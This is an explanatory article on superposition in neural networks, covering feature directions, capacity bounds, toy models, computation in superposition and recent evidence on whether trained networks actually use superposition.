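# Superposition in neural networks, and what samples of activations can reveal about features and circuits

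## Features, directions and superposition

An artificial neural network processes an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, in a series of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers from the numbers that earlier layers produced. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that uses these numbers and the network's weights to try to work out how the network arrives at its output. One obstacle is that a layer may represent more properties of the input than it has numbers, which researchers call superposition. They then can't read each property off a single number, so they have to estimate the properties from a limited sample of the network's activity, and the estimates can be wrong.

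For each token (a word or piece of a word) or image in the input, a layer produces a list of numbers called an activation vector, h. The length of the list is the layer's width, m, which the network's designers choose and which is the same for every input. The vector h is an arrow in an m-dimensional space called the activation space.

Current language models are mostly transformers, and the most important activation vector in a transformer is the residual stream, a running sum kept separately for each token. The sum starts as the token's embedding, a vector the network looks up for that token. Each layer reads from the sum through a linear map and adds its result back. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) gives the stream's width as hundreds of dimensions in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. The layers are of two kinds: attention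 layers, which move information between tokens, and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. An MLP layer maps what it reads to a larger set of units, applies a nonlinear function to each unit, then maps the results back to the stream's width and adds them to the stream. It typically has four times as many units as the stream has dimensions, so after 25 MLP layers, 100 times as many units as dimensions have written to the stream.

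*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reserves the word "neuron" for coordinates that the architecture singles out. In this stricter usage, those MLP units are neurons but the coordinates of the residual stream are not. The nonlinear function acts on each MLP unit separately, which somewhat favors aligning meaningful properties with single units. Nothing comparable applies to the residual stream, because the network would behave identically if the whole stream were rotated and every weight matrix that touches it were rotated to match. It therefore makes sense to ask what MLP neuron 412 responds to, but coordinate 412 of the residual stream is an arbitrary choice of axis.

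### Features as directions

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the text being in French or the image containing a dog. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists neurons, linear directions and circuit components among the things that researchers call features, and attributes the variety to real disagreement about the right level of analysis. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) separates the content of a representation (the property) from its vehicle (whatever inside the network carries it). Here "feature" always means the content. The vehicle is the feature direction, the direction in activation space along which the network encodes the feature's value.

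With d features, the standard model of an activation vector is a weighted sum:

h = f1·w1 + f2·w2 + ... + fd·wd

Each f measures how strongly a feature is present in this input, and each w is that feature's direction, a fixed vector of length m. The features may be complicated, nonlinear functions of the input, but the activation vector is a linear function of the feature values.

An invented model has a two-dimensional layer and two features. Feature 1 is "the reader is a child", with direction w1 = (1, 0). Feature 2 is "the text is about animals", with direction w2 = (0.6, 0.8). A veterinary paper has f1 = 0 and f2 = 1, so h = (0.6, 0.8). Projecting h onto w1 to measure feature 1 gives 0.6, although the true value is 0. This false signal is interference, and it comes entirely from the overlap between the two directions. A better readout, the first coordinate of h minus 0.75 times the second,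 avoids the interference because the contribution of feature 2 cancels whatever its value.

The linear representation hypothesis is the assumption that real activations have this additive form. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) states it as an approximation that holds for a given list of properties over a given distribution of inputs. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reviews a case that shows why both qualifications matter. Nanda and colleagues studied a small model trained on records of the board game Othello, using linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on activations to read out a property chosen in advance. The probes distinguished "my" stones from "your" stones with 99% accuracy, but black stones from white with only 62 to 75%. The network therefore had a linear representation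 of the board, but of a different feature from the one the researchers first had in mind. The black and white result alone would look like evidence for a nonlinear code.

Lee and colleagues also distinguish a strong form of the hypothesis (all features are linear directions) from a weak one (some are). *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls a version of the strong form "almost certainly false" for transformer language models, but grants that directions approximate many features well. The best-known counterexamples are the days of the week and the months of the year, which several language models represent in a circle. Even these are open to dispute. Prieto and colleagues trained a small network to compress records of which of 10,000 common words occur in a stretch of Wikipedia text. Each month word was by construction a separate, one-dimensional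 feature, but the twelve still formed a circle, with similar directions for months that tend to appear together.

By contrast, no counterexample can refute the weak form, because its defenders can always reply that the feature in question was not one of the "some". Lee and colleagues therefore want each claim tied to one model, one place in that model, one feature and one set of test data. Much of the literature does not do this and treats the hypothesis as justification for using linear methods. The methods in the following sections need only the weak form, but it must hold for the particular features under study, and investigators rarely know beforehand whether it does.

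### Superposition and its two conditions

Elhage and colleagues used "superposition" to mean having more features than dimensions. Prieto and colleagues define it more precisely, requiring a set of features to meet two conditions. The first, overlap, requires every feature's direction to be non-perpendicular to that of at least one other feature in the set. The second, recoverability, requires a single decoder to estimate every feature in the set to within a stated tolerance. A decoder is any fixed rule that takes h and returns estimates of the feature values. Its accuracy is usually measured by R², the share of a feature's variance that the decoder reproduces. An R² of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

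Without the recoverability requirement, the definition would be trivial, since any number of directions fit in a plane. Overlap is unavoidable when d exceeds m, because m dimensions have room for at most m mutually perpendicular directions. Features can also overlap when d is no greater than m. The child and animal features above overlap and are exactly recoverable, so they satisfy the definition with d = m = 2. The difficulties arise when d is greater than m.

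*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest example of representing more features than there are dimensions, with two features and one dimension. Each feature is either 0 or 1, independently of the other, and is 1 with probability p. The network represents them in opposite directions, so h = f1 − f2. The decoder reads a positive h as feature 1 and a negative h as feature 2. It makes a mistake only when both features are active, because they cancel and h is 0, the same as when neither is active. This happens with probability p², and R² for each feature is 1 − p/(1 − p). R² is about 0.99 when each feature is active on 1% of inputs, and falls to 0 when each is active on half of them.

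The example relies on sparsity, meaning that only a few features (at most k) are active on any one input, and on a decoder that treats positive and negative values differently. No purely linear decoder gets above R² = 0.5 here, however rare the features are. So a feature can be written linearly and still not be readable linearly, which makes a poor score from a linear probe weak evidence that the feature is absent. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) builds its theory on this distinction between writing and reading.

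### Why a mixed neuron is not enough

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several apparently unrelated things. The forum essay *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* mentions neurons in vision models that fire for both poetry and dice. It also cites an attempt to have GPT-4 explain the neurons of GPT-2, in which short explanations captured more than half of a neuron's variance for only 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons. Superposition would account for polysemanticity, since a model with more features than neurons must use some neurons for several features. But it is one explanation among several. Neurons can also be polysemantic in a model with no more features than neurons, if the feature directions are rotated so that they don't line up with individual neurons.

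If two features each have their own neuron, their directions are w1 = (1, 0) and w2 = (0, 1). Rotating both directions by 45 degrees gives, up to a common scale factor, w1 = (1, 1) and w2 = (−1, 1). Both neurons are now mixed, since the first carries f1 − f2 and the second carries f1 + f2. Adding the two neurons gives a multiple of f1, and subtracting the first from the second gives a multiple of f2. The directions are still perpendicular, so the features don't interfere, and by the overlap condition this is not superposition. Elhage and colleagues make the same point about whole layers, where every neuron can help represent every input even when the layer holds no more features than it has dimensions.

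Besides rotation, the way a network computes can also produce mixed neurons. A small network that has to multiply two numbers x and y can do it by approximating the squares of x + y and x − y and taking the difference. Its neurons then fire when either x or y is large, and an investigator who varies one number at a time would report them as polysemantic, even though the problem has only two dimensions. In such cases some rotation of the activation space separates the features, but no rotation can do so when there are more features than dimensions.

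### What researchers can observe

An investigator can run inputs through a trained network and record a sample of n activation vectors, each of length m. Everything on the right-hand side of the linear model is unknown: the directions, their number d, and the feature values on each input. For almost all trained networks, there is also no independent record of the features that the network uses against which to check the estimates. The task is to estimate the directions from the sample, though there may be more than m of them, and to say how far the estimates can be trusted.

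The usual output of such an attempt is a dictionary, a list of estimated directions whose sparse combinations approximate the recorded vectors. The most common tool for producing one is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network fitted to the activations. Each unit of a fitted dictionary is called a latent. Careful authors prefer that word to "feature" because it is an open question whether a latent matches a feature. The investigator picks the number of latents before fitting, so it is not evidence about the value of d. Shi and colleagues repeat a warning from the makers of one large public collection of SAEs that having 30 million latents would not establish that there are 30 million features. "Latent" is also easy to confuse with "latent space", which in much of machine learning means the m-dimensional activation space. A fitted dictionary usually has far more than m latents.

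A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and their connections that is said to produce some behaviour. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) describes the aim of finding circuits as identifying the minimal subnetwork responsible for a behaviour. When the parts are latents from a dictionary, errors in the dictionary carry over into the circuit.

### Six strengths of claim

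Suppose a model answers questions and uses simpler words for children. The claim "the network has a feature for child readers" can mean quite different things. Shi and colleagues sort such claims into six levels of strength, which apply to this example as follows.

1. *Represented.* Some decoder, given h, guesses whether the reader is a child better than a guess made without h.
2. *Readable.* A decoder of a stated kind, for instance a linear one, recovers the feature's value to a stated tolerance, such as R² of at least 0.95.
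3. *Identified.* The direction w1 itself has come out of the sample, leaving open only its place in the list, its sign and its scale.
4. *Able to substitute.* With h replaced by the dictionary's reconstruction of it, the model goes on answering as before.
5. *Causally used.* Pushing h along w1 on an adult's question makes the answer simpler, or removing that component on a child's question makes it harder, and the effect travels by the claimed route.
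6. *Part of a computation that predicts new cases.* Suppose the account is that the feature acts through one MLP layer, which suppresses technical terms. It then predicts that the push will do nothing once that layer is switched off, and that a child's question about tax law will get an answer without jargon. Nobody used these cases to build the account, and they come out as predicted.

Shi and colleagues deny that each numbered claim includes the ones before it. The first claim is very weak. If texts for children are often about animals, a decoder can beat the baseline by detecting mentions of animals, so the claim is true even of a layer with no separate direction for child readers.

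A probe can recover a feature perfectly and still give the wrong direction for it. In the two-dimensional layer, the readout that recovered feature 1 perfectly was (1, −0.75), which points about 37 degrees away from w1. When the features are unknown, their directions are even harder to identify, because more than one set of directions may fit the same sample.

Similarly, substitution fails to settle the mechanism because the wrong terms can add up to the right vector. A child's question about animals gives h = (1.6, 0.8). One dictionary might rebuild that vector from w1 and w2, and another from a single latent along (2, 1) that stands for "child asking about animals". Later layers receive the same numbers either way, so the model gives the same answer with both dictionaries. Because (2, 1) is partly made of w1, pushing along it would also simplify the model's language, so an investigator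 could see the expected effect and still have the wrong unit.

Published definitions of "feature" differ in how much of this they require. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reserves the term for a structure that both predicts a concept and is causally relevant to it, and adds that a candidate may be only one of several representations of that concept in the model. Lee and colleagues treat prediction and use as separate claims that need separate tests. Keeping them separate is safer when reading reports of features, because a probe result is evidence about the first two strengths but does not test the other four.

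## How many features a layer can hold

Feature directions must overlap once d exceeds m, so the number of features a layer can hold depends on how much interference is tolerable, how many features are active at once, and how later layers read them.

### Nearly perpendicular directions

The overlap between two directions of length 1 is their inner product, which is 0 if they are perpendicular and 1 or −1 if they lie along the same line. Suppose a layer can tolerate any overlap between −e and e. We can estimate how many directions fit by choosing them at random and working out how many we can choose before some pair is bound to overlap too much.

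To make a random direction, toss a coin for each of the m coordinates and set it to 1/√m or −1/√m. The length is then exactly 1. The overlap between two such directions is an average of m random signs, which is usually close to 0 (its typical size is 1/√m). Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages of this kind, shows that the overlap is larger than e with probability at most 2·exp(−m·e²/2). N directions form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so the probability that at least one pair overlaps too much is less than

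N² · exp(−m·e²/2).

As long as this quantity is no more than 1, there is some chance that every pair passes, so a suitable set of N directions must exist. Solving for N gives

N ≈ exp(m·e²/4).

With m = 4,096 and e = 0.1, the exponent is 10.24 and N, the number of directions, is about 28,000. With e = 0.2, the exponent is 40.96 and N is about 6×10^17. N grows exponentially with the width m, so doubling m squares N.

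The formula gives a lower bound on how many directions fit, and for small overlaps this bound is far too low. At e = 0.05 it gives 13 directions, although the 4,096 coordinate axes don't overlap at all. Random directions only outnumber the axes once e is above about 0.09. For a fixed e, though, no arrangement can make the number of directions grow faster than exponentially with the dimension. This follows from a theorem by Alon that *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* uses in its proofs.

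### The least overlap possible

There is also a minimum amount of overlap for any d directions of length 1 in m dimensions, when d is greater than m. Write all the overlaps, including each direction's overlap with itself, in a d-by-d table. The diagonal entries are all 1 and add up to d. Since the directions have only m coordinates, the table has at most m nonzero eigenvalues, and these also add up to d. The sum of the squared entries equals the sum of the squared eigenvalues, which is smallest when all m eigenvalues equal d/m. The squared entries therefore add up to at least d²/m. Taking away the d ones on the diagonal leaves a total squared overlap of at least

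d(d − m)/m,

with each pair counted twice. The largest squared overlap can't be smaller than the average one, so at least one pair must have an overlap of size √((d − m)/(m(d − 1))) or more. This is the Welch bound. For 28,000 directions in 4,096 dimensions it is about 0.014, well below the 0.1 that the random construction guarantees. It never rises above 1/√m however many features there are, so it is a weak constraint when d is very large.

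The sum of a feature's squared overlaps with the others is a better measure of interference than any single overlap. If the overlaps are spread evenly, this sum is (d − m)/m, or about 5.8 in this example. When all 28,000 features vary at once, independently and by the same amount, and a decoder reads each along its own direction, the interference in each reading has nearly six times the variance of the signal. With the same directions but only 50 active features, each with a value of 1 or −1 at random, the variance of the interference falls to about 0.01 and its typical size to 0.1.

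Choosing better readout directions also helps, as it did for the child and animal features. Shi and colleagues show that when every feature varies at once and the overlaps are as small as possible, the best linear readout cuts the error by a factor of d/m (6.8 here) compared with reading each feature along its own direction. The error is still as large as if the layer had stored m features perfectly and dropped the other d − m.

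### Two features on a line and three in a plane

A nonlinear decoder can do much better, even when the overlap is as bad as possible. In the earlier example of two features in one dimension, with h = f1 − f2, the decoder can use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), a function that replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves other numbers alone. It estimates f1 as ReLU(h) and f2 as ReLU(−h). Each estimate is off by 1 when both features are active, which has probability p², and is otherwise correct, so the average squared error for each feature is p². The variance of each feature is p(1 − p), so

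R² = 1 − p²/(p(1 − p)) = 1 − p/(1 − p),

the value given earlier.

For a linear decoder, the best possible R² is the squared correlation between f1 and h. Their covariance is p(1 − p), which is also the variance of f1. The variance of h is twice that, because h contains two independent features. R² is therefore 1/2 for every p, since half the variance of h comes from feature 2 and a linear decoder cannot remove it.

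The network could instead use the whole dimension for feature 1 and always output 0 for feature 2. The total squared error would then be p, compared with 2p² when the features share the dimension. Sharing gives a lower error whenever p is below 1/2, and at p = 0.01 the error is 50 times smaller.

Three features fit in a plane at 120 degrees to each other, so that each pair has an overlap of −1/2. If only feature 1 is active, with a positive value t, then reading along the three directions gives t, −t/2 and −t/2. ReLU removes the two negative readings, leaving the exact original values. If features 1 and 2 both have the value 1, the readings are 1/2, 1/2 and −1, so the ReLU decoder picks out the right features but halves their values.

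A different decoder can recover those values exactly. The three directions add up to zero, so adding the same amount to all three feature values leaves h the same, but any other change to them alters h. If feature values are never negative and at least one of the three is known to be 0, only one set of values fits h.

But if all three features are active with the value 1, h is the zero vector, the same as when none is active, so no decoder can tell the two cases apart. The values 2, 1, 1 also produce the same vector as 1, 0, 0. These three directions are spread as far apart as a plane allows, so good spacing doesn't guarantee recovery. Recovery also depends on which combinations of features occur.

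### Superposition in toy models

These arrangements were worked out by hand. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues tested whether training would produce similar ones. They used synthetic inputs so that they would know every feature. Each input x is a list of d feature values. Each value is 0 with probability S, which they call the sparsity, and otherwise falls anywhere between 0 and 1 with equal likelihood. A small network compresses the list to m numbers and tries to reconstruct it:

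h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of the matrix W is the direction of feature i. The decoder uses the same matrix transposed, so it reads each feature along its own direction and then adds an adjustable constant, the bias b. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error, with each feature's error multiplied by an importance, I:

L = Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², summed over features and inputs.

In one experiment, a network compressed 20 features into five dimensions, with each feature 30% less important than the one before. Without a ReLU, the network represented the five most important features in perpendicular directions and dropped the rest, however sparse the features were. With a ReLU, it did the same when features were always active. As features became sparser, it stored more than five by putting features in superposition, starting with the less important ones and eventually including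 all 20.

Representing one more feature reduces the error on that feature but adds interference to others. Without a ReLU, positive and negative interference both increase the loss, and storing more features than dimensions never lowers it overall. A ReLU sets negative outputs to zero, so negative interference adds no loss when only one feature is active. A negative bias can also cancel small positive interference, though it reduces the outputs for active features too. Interference still causes errors when several features are active together, but this is rare if the features are sparse.

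Elhage and colleagues also trained networks with two features and one dimension, varying the sparsity and the importance of the second feature. The network either dropped the second feature, gave it the whole dimension or stored the two in opposite directions, with sharp boundaries between these outcomes. A calculation comparing the losses of these three solutions predicted similar boundaries but missed a fourth outcome. Shi and colleagues describe an exact calculation by Tom McGrath, published as a comment on Elhage and colleagues' paper, which found that the network can also store both features in the same direction, mixing them up, when both are important and not very sparse.

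When all features were equally important, the networks often arranged them in small regular shapes, with different groups in perpendicular subspaces. If every feature's direction has length 1, a feature's share of a dimension is 1 divided by the sum of its squared dot products with all features, including itself. These shares add up to at most m, the number of dimensions.

| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Overlaps between features | Share of a dimension per feature |
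|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | −1 | 1/2 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | −1/2 | 2/3 |
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | −1/3 | 3/4 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 0.31 and −0.81 | 2/5 |

All four shapes have the minimum total squared overlap, d(d − m)/m. The pentagon fits the most features per dimension, but its neighbouring directions interfere positively, so it needs a negative bias. In an experiment with five features of varying importance in two dimensions, the pentagon appeared at 90% sparsity. At 80%, the network stored only four features, as two opposite pairs.

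Elhage and colleagues suspected that this tidy geometry was partly specific to their model, and later work supports them. Shi and colleagues report that a toy model with a different loss tends to form one large block of overlapping features rather than small shapes, and that correlated features form clusters and circles. The shapes therefore depend on the training objective and the data, and real networks may not contain them.

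### Storing examples instead of features

The toy networks trained on an unlimited supply of new inputs. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) trained the same kind of network on a limited set. They used 10,000 features, each active on 0.1% of inputs, and the layer had two dimensions in the main experiments. They also rescaled every input to the same length, which makes memorisation easier.

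When the training set was small, the network stored the individual training examples rather than the features. The examples' activation vectors formed a regular polygon with one corner for each example, while the feature directions were scattered irregularly. With many thousands of examples, the network stored five of the features as a pentagon and largely ignored the others. Between these two sizes, adding training data made the error on new inputs rise before it fell, a pattern known as double descent.

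Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher, replicated the result in a comment published with the paper, though the switch to features came at 20,000 examples instead of 5,000. He found that two-dimensional networks with very different sparsities all switched once each feature had appeared about ten times in the training set. The pattern was less clean with more dimensions. In one run with 30,000 examples, a single example took the place of one of the five features because it occurred five times.

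Directions in a regular geometric arrangement may represent memorised examples, so the arrangement alone does not show that a network has learned general features. Henighan and colleagues left open whether real models memorise in the same way.

### The width needed to read the features

Counting nearly perpendicular directions overstates how many features a layer can hold, because interference from active features adds up. If 6×10^17 directions overlap by up to 0.2, five active features could together produce a false reading of 1 for an inactive feature, as large as the reading for an active one. A useful count must be based on a stated limit on how many features may be active at once and a stated decoder.

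Suppose one fixed linear map must read every feature to within e, for every combination of up to k active features with values between −1 and 1. It is enough to keep every overlap below e/k, since k such overlaps add up to less than e. Putting e/k in place of e in the earlier estimate gives a width of about

m ≈ 4k²·ln(d)/e².

The number of features can still grow exponentially with the width, but the width required grows with the square of the number of features active at once. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* proves that no choice of feature directions and linear readouts can do much better. For d features with k active at once, the width must be at least of order (k²/log k)·log(d/k).

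The proof considers the overlap between each feature's readout direction and every other feature's direction. If the layer is too narrow, every sufficiently large group of features contains a pair whose overlap exceeds e/k. This makes so many such pairs that at least one feature's readout overlaps this strongly with 2k others. At least k of those overlaps have the same sign. When those k features are active together, their interference shifts the first feature's reading by more than e.

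Accurate reading depends on the overlap between readouts and features, so features with similar directions can still be told apart. The same paper constructs features whose directions are all nearly parallel but which one linear map still reads accurately. It adds one long vector to every feature direction and a second long vector, nearly perpendicular to the first, to every readout. If all the feature and readout vectors must have lengths close to 1, accurate reading requires nearly perpendicular features.

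Adding a bias and a ReLU to the readout doesn't remove the near-k² requirement. This is consistent with the two-feature example, where the ReLU decoder had a far higher R² than any linear one. R² is an average over inputs, so a rare collision barely lowers it, whereas the width bound covers every combination of active features.

A decoder that uses sparsity more fully needs less width. One such method, basis pursuit, picks the list of feature values with the smallest sum of absolute values among those that would produce h. With suitable directions, such as random ones, it recovers every combination of up to k features exactly at a width of order k·log(d/k). With a million features, going from 10 active to 100 multiplies this width by about 8, but it multiplies k²·log(d) by 100. Basis pursuit requires known directions, which an investigator usually has to estimate from data first.

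The number of features a layer can hold is usually limited by the need to extract them with a simple operation, rather than by how much information the layer can carry. Recording which 100 of a million features are active takes about 1,470 bits, while 4,096 numbers with 8 usable bits each can carry more than 32,000. But each layer of a network starts with a linear map, so the next layer cannot use a feature in one step if only an optimisation procedure can recover it.

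The k² requirement also reflects the worst possible combination of features, which may never occur. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, asks instead how wide a layer must be for a linear readout to work with high probability on one given set of active features. If the directions are random and there is no other noise, a width of

m = (2k/e²)·ln(2d/δ)

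is enough to keep every error below e with probability at least 1 − δ. This is linear in k. Take m = 4,096, a million features and an error of at most 1/2, which is just enough to separate a feature with the value 1 from an inactive one. The worst-case construction above guarantees correct readings for up to 4 active features. Vompa's formula allows 26, with a 1% chance of failure.

Vompa checked the theory in simulations with up to 4,096 features and 512 dimensions, running 40,000 trials for each setting. A closely related approximation predicted the failure rate well when failures were rare. But the guarantee assumes that feature directions are random, and its probability is taken over both the directions and the input. The directions in a trained network are fixed, and related features, such as the months, may have similar directions. Some combinations of features could then fail every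 time they occur.

Vompa also points out that the usual SAE has a one-step encoder, which is subject to the limits on linear reading, whereas a transformer can in principle run an iterative nonlinear procedure over several layers. A network might therefore use features packed too densely for an SAE to read.

### Computing with features in superposition

Networks also have to compute new features from the ones they have stored, which takes more width than storing features does. For example, the logical AND of two features is 1 only if both are active, and a single neuron can compute it as ReLU(f1 + f2 − 1). If each AND has its own neuron, a layer can compute no more ANDs than it has neurons. Whether it can compute more depends on how far the ANDs can share neurons.

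Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, derive a lower limit on a network's width by counting. Suppose a network of a given design must be able to rearrange d features into any order, given the right weights. There are d! possible orders, so the weights must contain at least log₂(d!) bits to specify one of them, or about 18.5 million bits for a million features. A network with a few m-by-m weight matrices and a fixed number of bits per weight holds only on the order of m² bits, so its width m must be at least of order √(d·log d). Representing the features without rearranging them takes a width of only order log d if only a few are active at once.

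The same limit applies to a network that must be able to compute any chosen list of d ANDs, even if the network is wrong on a fixed share, below half, of the relevant inputs. A layer of width m can therefore compute at most on the order of m²/log m features. For m = 4,096, that is in the low millions, up to an unknown constant factor, compared with the 6×10^17 directions that fit with overlaps of 0.2.

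Adler and Shavit also construct networks that come close to the limit, with a width of order √d·log d. In the simplest case, each AND gets its own random set of neurons, and the network sends both inputs to that set. Different sets share neurons, which creates stray signals, but averaging over each set weakens them and a threshold then removes them. The construction assumes at most two active inputs. Allowing k active inputs multiplies the required network size by a factor of order k·2^k·log d, which quickly becomes impractical as k grows.

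The limit applies to networks that must be able to compute any task of a certain kind, but a single fixed task can require a smaller network. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) consider a layer that computes the AND of every pair among d features, which makes d(d − 1)/2 outputs. They connect each neuron to a random subset of the features and give it a bias of −1, so that it responds only when at least two features in its subset are active. To read the AND of features 1 and 2, a decoder averages the activations of the neurons connected to both. Other active features sometimes activate these neurons too, but sparsity keeps the resulting error small.

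For a fixed number of active features and a fixed error, the required width grows roughly as the square root of the number of features, d, if the inputs are in superposition. If each input has its own coordinate, a width of order (log d)^8 is enough. These results describe growth for very large d, and we can infer little from them about networks of realistic size. For a million features, for example, Shi and colleagues calculate that (log₂ d)^8 is about 25 billion.

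Hänni and colleagues also prove that a linear map can read all the pairwise ANDs of the input features from a sufficiently wide layer with random weights. A probe might therefore find the feature "the reader is a child and the text is about animals" in a layer that never learned to compute it.

Errors can build up when one such computation feeds into another. A feature may be unusable for further computation if a linear threshold separates the inputs that have it from those that don't by only a tiny margin. Hänni and colleagues prove that two features can each be separable in this way while their AND isn't separable even after another MLP layer. They place error-correcting layers between the computing layers to deal with the build-up. Adler and Shavit's construction recovers exact values at each stage, so it can be repeated without accumulating error.

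None of these constructions shows that training would find such a solution. Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to output the absolute values of sparse features, and it shared neurons between features. Shi and colleagues review a more contested case, in which Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 features. The network achieved a lower loss than it would have by handling 50 features perfectly and ignoring the rest, which looked like computation in superposition. Bhagat and colleagues then found that the network's design had mixed a linear combination of the inputs into the target, and that the advantage disappeared without this mixing.

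On a clean version of the task, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found that a network trained on squared error handled half of the 100 features and dropped the rest. When they trained on the fourth power of the error, which penalises large mistakes much more heavily, the network handled all 100. Each feature used five to seven neurons, and each neuron served ten to twelve features.

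## Checking whether a network is in superposition

The width limits determine how many features a layer could hold, but not whether a particular trained layer holds more features than it has dimensions. Much of the field has assumed that it does and fitted dictionaries on that basis. If the assumption is wrong and the features line up with neurons, an investigator can study the neurons directly and avoid the errors that a dictionary adds. Researchers began to dispute the assumption openly in late 2026, and one of the leading doubters had helped find the original evidence for it.

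### Mixed neurons can arise by chance

Chance can also produce polysemantic neurons in a layer with no shortage of dimensions, as can rotated directions and certain ways of computing. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) cites a result by Lecomte and colleagues, who showed that neurons come to represent multiple features even when there are plenty of neurons for all of them. Because a network starts with random weights, some neuron happens to respond to a given feature slightly more than the others do, and training amplifies this difference. The same neuron can start with the strongest response to two unrelated features. Lecomte and colleagues call the result incidental polysemanticity.

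A rough calculation shows how common this could be. If each of d features settles on one of N neurons at random, the expected number of pairs that share a neuron is

d(d − 1)/(2N).

If 100 features are each assigned at random to one of 1,000 neurons, about five pairs of features will share a neuron on average, even though at least 900 neurons have no feature. The expected number of pairs drops below one only at about 5,000 neurons. Sharing caused by a shortage of neurons should instead stop once there are enough for each feature to have its own. Training the same network at several widths can therefore help to separate the two explanations, which a list of mixed neurons from one network can't do.

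Some neurons that seem polysemantic are responding to a single word with several meanings. If a neuron fires on passages about rivers and passages about savings accounts, a metric that counts concepts will score it as polysemantic, even though it may only be responding to the word "bank". *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* identifies shared word forms as a confound in such metrics that earlier studies had not checked for.

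### Evidence from the residual stream

Better evidence comes from cases where the number of features is known. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, which Anthropic published in August 2026, examines a one-layer transformer with a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and a residual stream of 256 dimensions. The network has to represent every token, so the tokens' directions must overlap.

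One path through this model runs straight from the input token to the prediction. Multiplying the matrices along it gives a "virtual weight" for each pair of tokens, which measures how strongly the first token pushes the model towards predicting the second. For the token "IN", the largest virtual weight is for "utions" as the next token. But "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data, so this weight can only make the predictions worse. If training could set each pair's weight separately, we wouldn't expect this one to be large. It is probably large because thousands of tokens share 256 dimensions, so adjusting the weights that matter also changes others. The harm is small because the effects of other paths usually outweigh it. By the study's measure, the weight affects the output about 1,000 times less than the most effective weights from the same token.

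The researchers also wrote out the virtual weights between tokens, positions, outputs and the latents of a dictionary fitted to the MLP layer. There are about 331 million of these, and the ones that improve the original model's predictions outnumber its 2.9 million parameters. The researchers call this a crude benchmark and suspect that a better choice of units would need fewer weights. The example of "IN" and "utions" is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on the dictionary.

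Dictionaries provide another kind of evidence. If a layer had only m features, a dictionary with many more than m latents should not reveal any others, yet researchers have used latents from such dictionaries to detect and change particular behaviours. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applies SAEs to InceptionV1, a 2014 image classifier whose early layers contain neurons that detect curves. The SAEs revealed additional curve detectors that filled gaps in the set of curve-detecting neurons, and they split some polysemantic neurons into more coherent parts. So a list of what each neuron does can leave out features that the layer represents. However, some of the extra latents may be fragments of a single feature.

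### Does the loss shrink as the theory predicts?

The third line of evidence is how language models improve as they get wider. Suppose a layer with m dimensions stores far more than m features, in directions spread roughly evenly. The squared overlap between two directions then averages 1/m. Interference adds a squared error proportional to this squared overlap, so the loss should fall as 1/m too. Liu and colleagues (2025) made this argument for a toy model, and their simulations supported it. For open-weight language models, Shi and colleagues report a fitted exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04, against a predicted 1. Doubling the width therefore divides the width-dependent part of the loss by about 1.88 instead of 2.

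That is close, though the gap is more than twice the stated uncertainty. The prediction also depends on how common the features are. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature falls as i^(−α) with α large enough, the exponent in the toy model approaches 2(α − 1) instead. Liu and colleagues treated tokens as the features and measured an α near 1, which is in the range where the 1/m rule should apply.

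Their measurements of overlap come from the output matrix, which turns the final activation vector into a score for each token, so they provide little evidence about earlier layers. Larger models in a family also tend to be deeper, not just wider, so a good fit against width can have other causes. Shi and colleagues want experiments that change the width or the feature frequencies and check whether interference predicts the resulting loss. Until someone runs them, the exponent is little more than a reason to take superposition seriously in the output matrix.

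### The case that neurons are "already clean"

For years, the standard example of superposition was a circuit that Nick Cammarata and Chris Olah found in InceptionV1 in 2019. A car feature appeared to spread into neurons that otherwise responded to dogs. They concluded that the network was storing the car feature in the dog neurons so that later layers could read it back out. Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, withdrew that interpretation in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026). He reports that no later neuron reads the car feature from the dog neurons, and he knows of no other published circuit that fits this pattern.

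The best-known polysemantic neuron in the same network responded to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. Cammarata now says it detects a V shape that both contain, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary of an MIT Technology Review interview.

The definition of superposition requires only that some decoder could read a feature, so finding that no part of the network uses the feature doesn't strictly rule out superposition. But a stored copy that nothing uses can't lower the loss, and the original argument was that superposition arises because it lowers the loss.

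Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with later architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same. In the last layer, where researchers had once found almost no interpretable neurons, 99 to 100% of neurons became easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes gave similar results. The smaller versions had coarser neurons, such as a single neuron for many kinds of car, but these neurons did not mix unrelated things.

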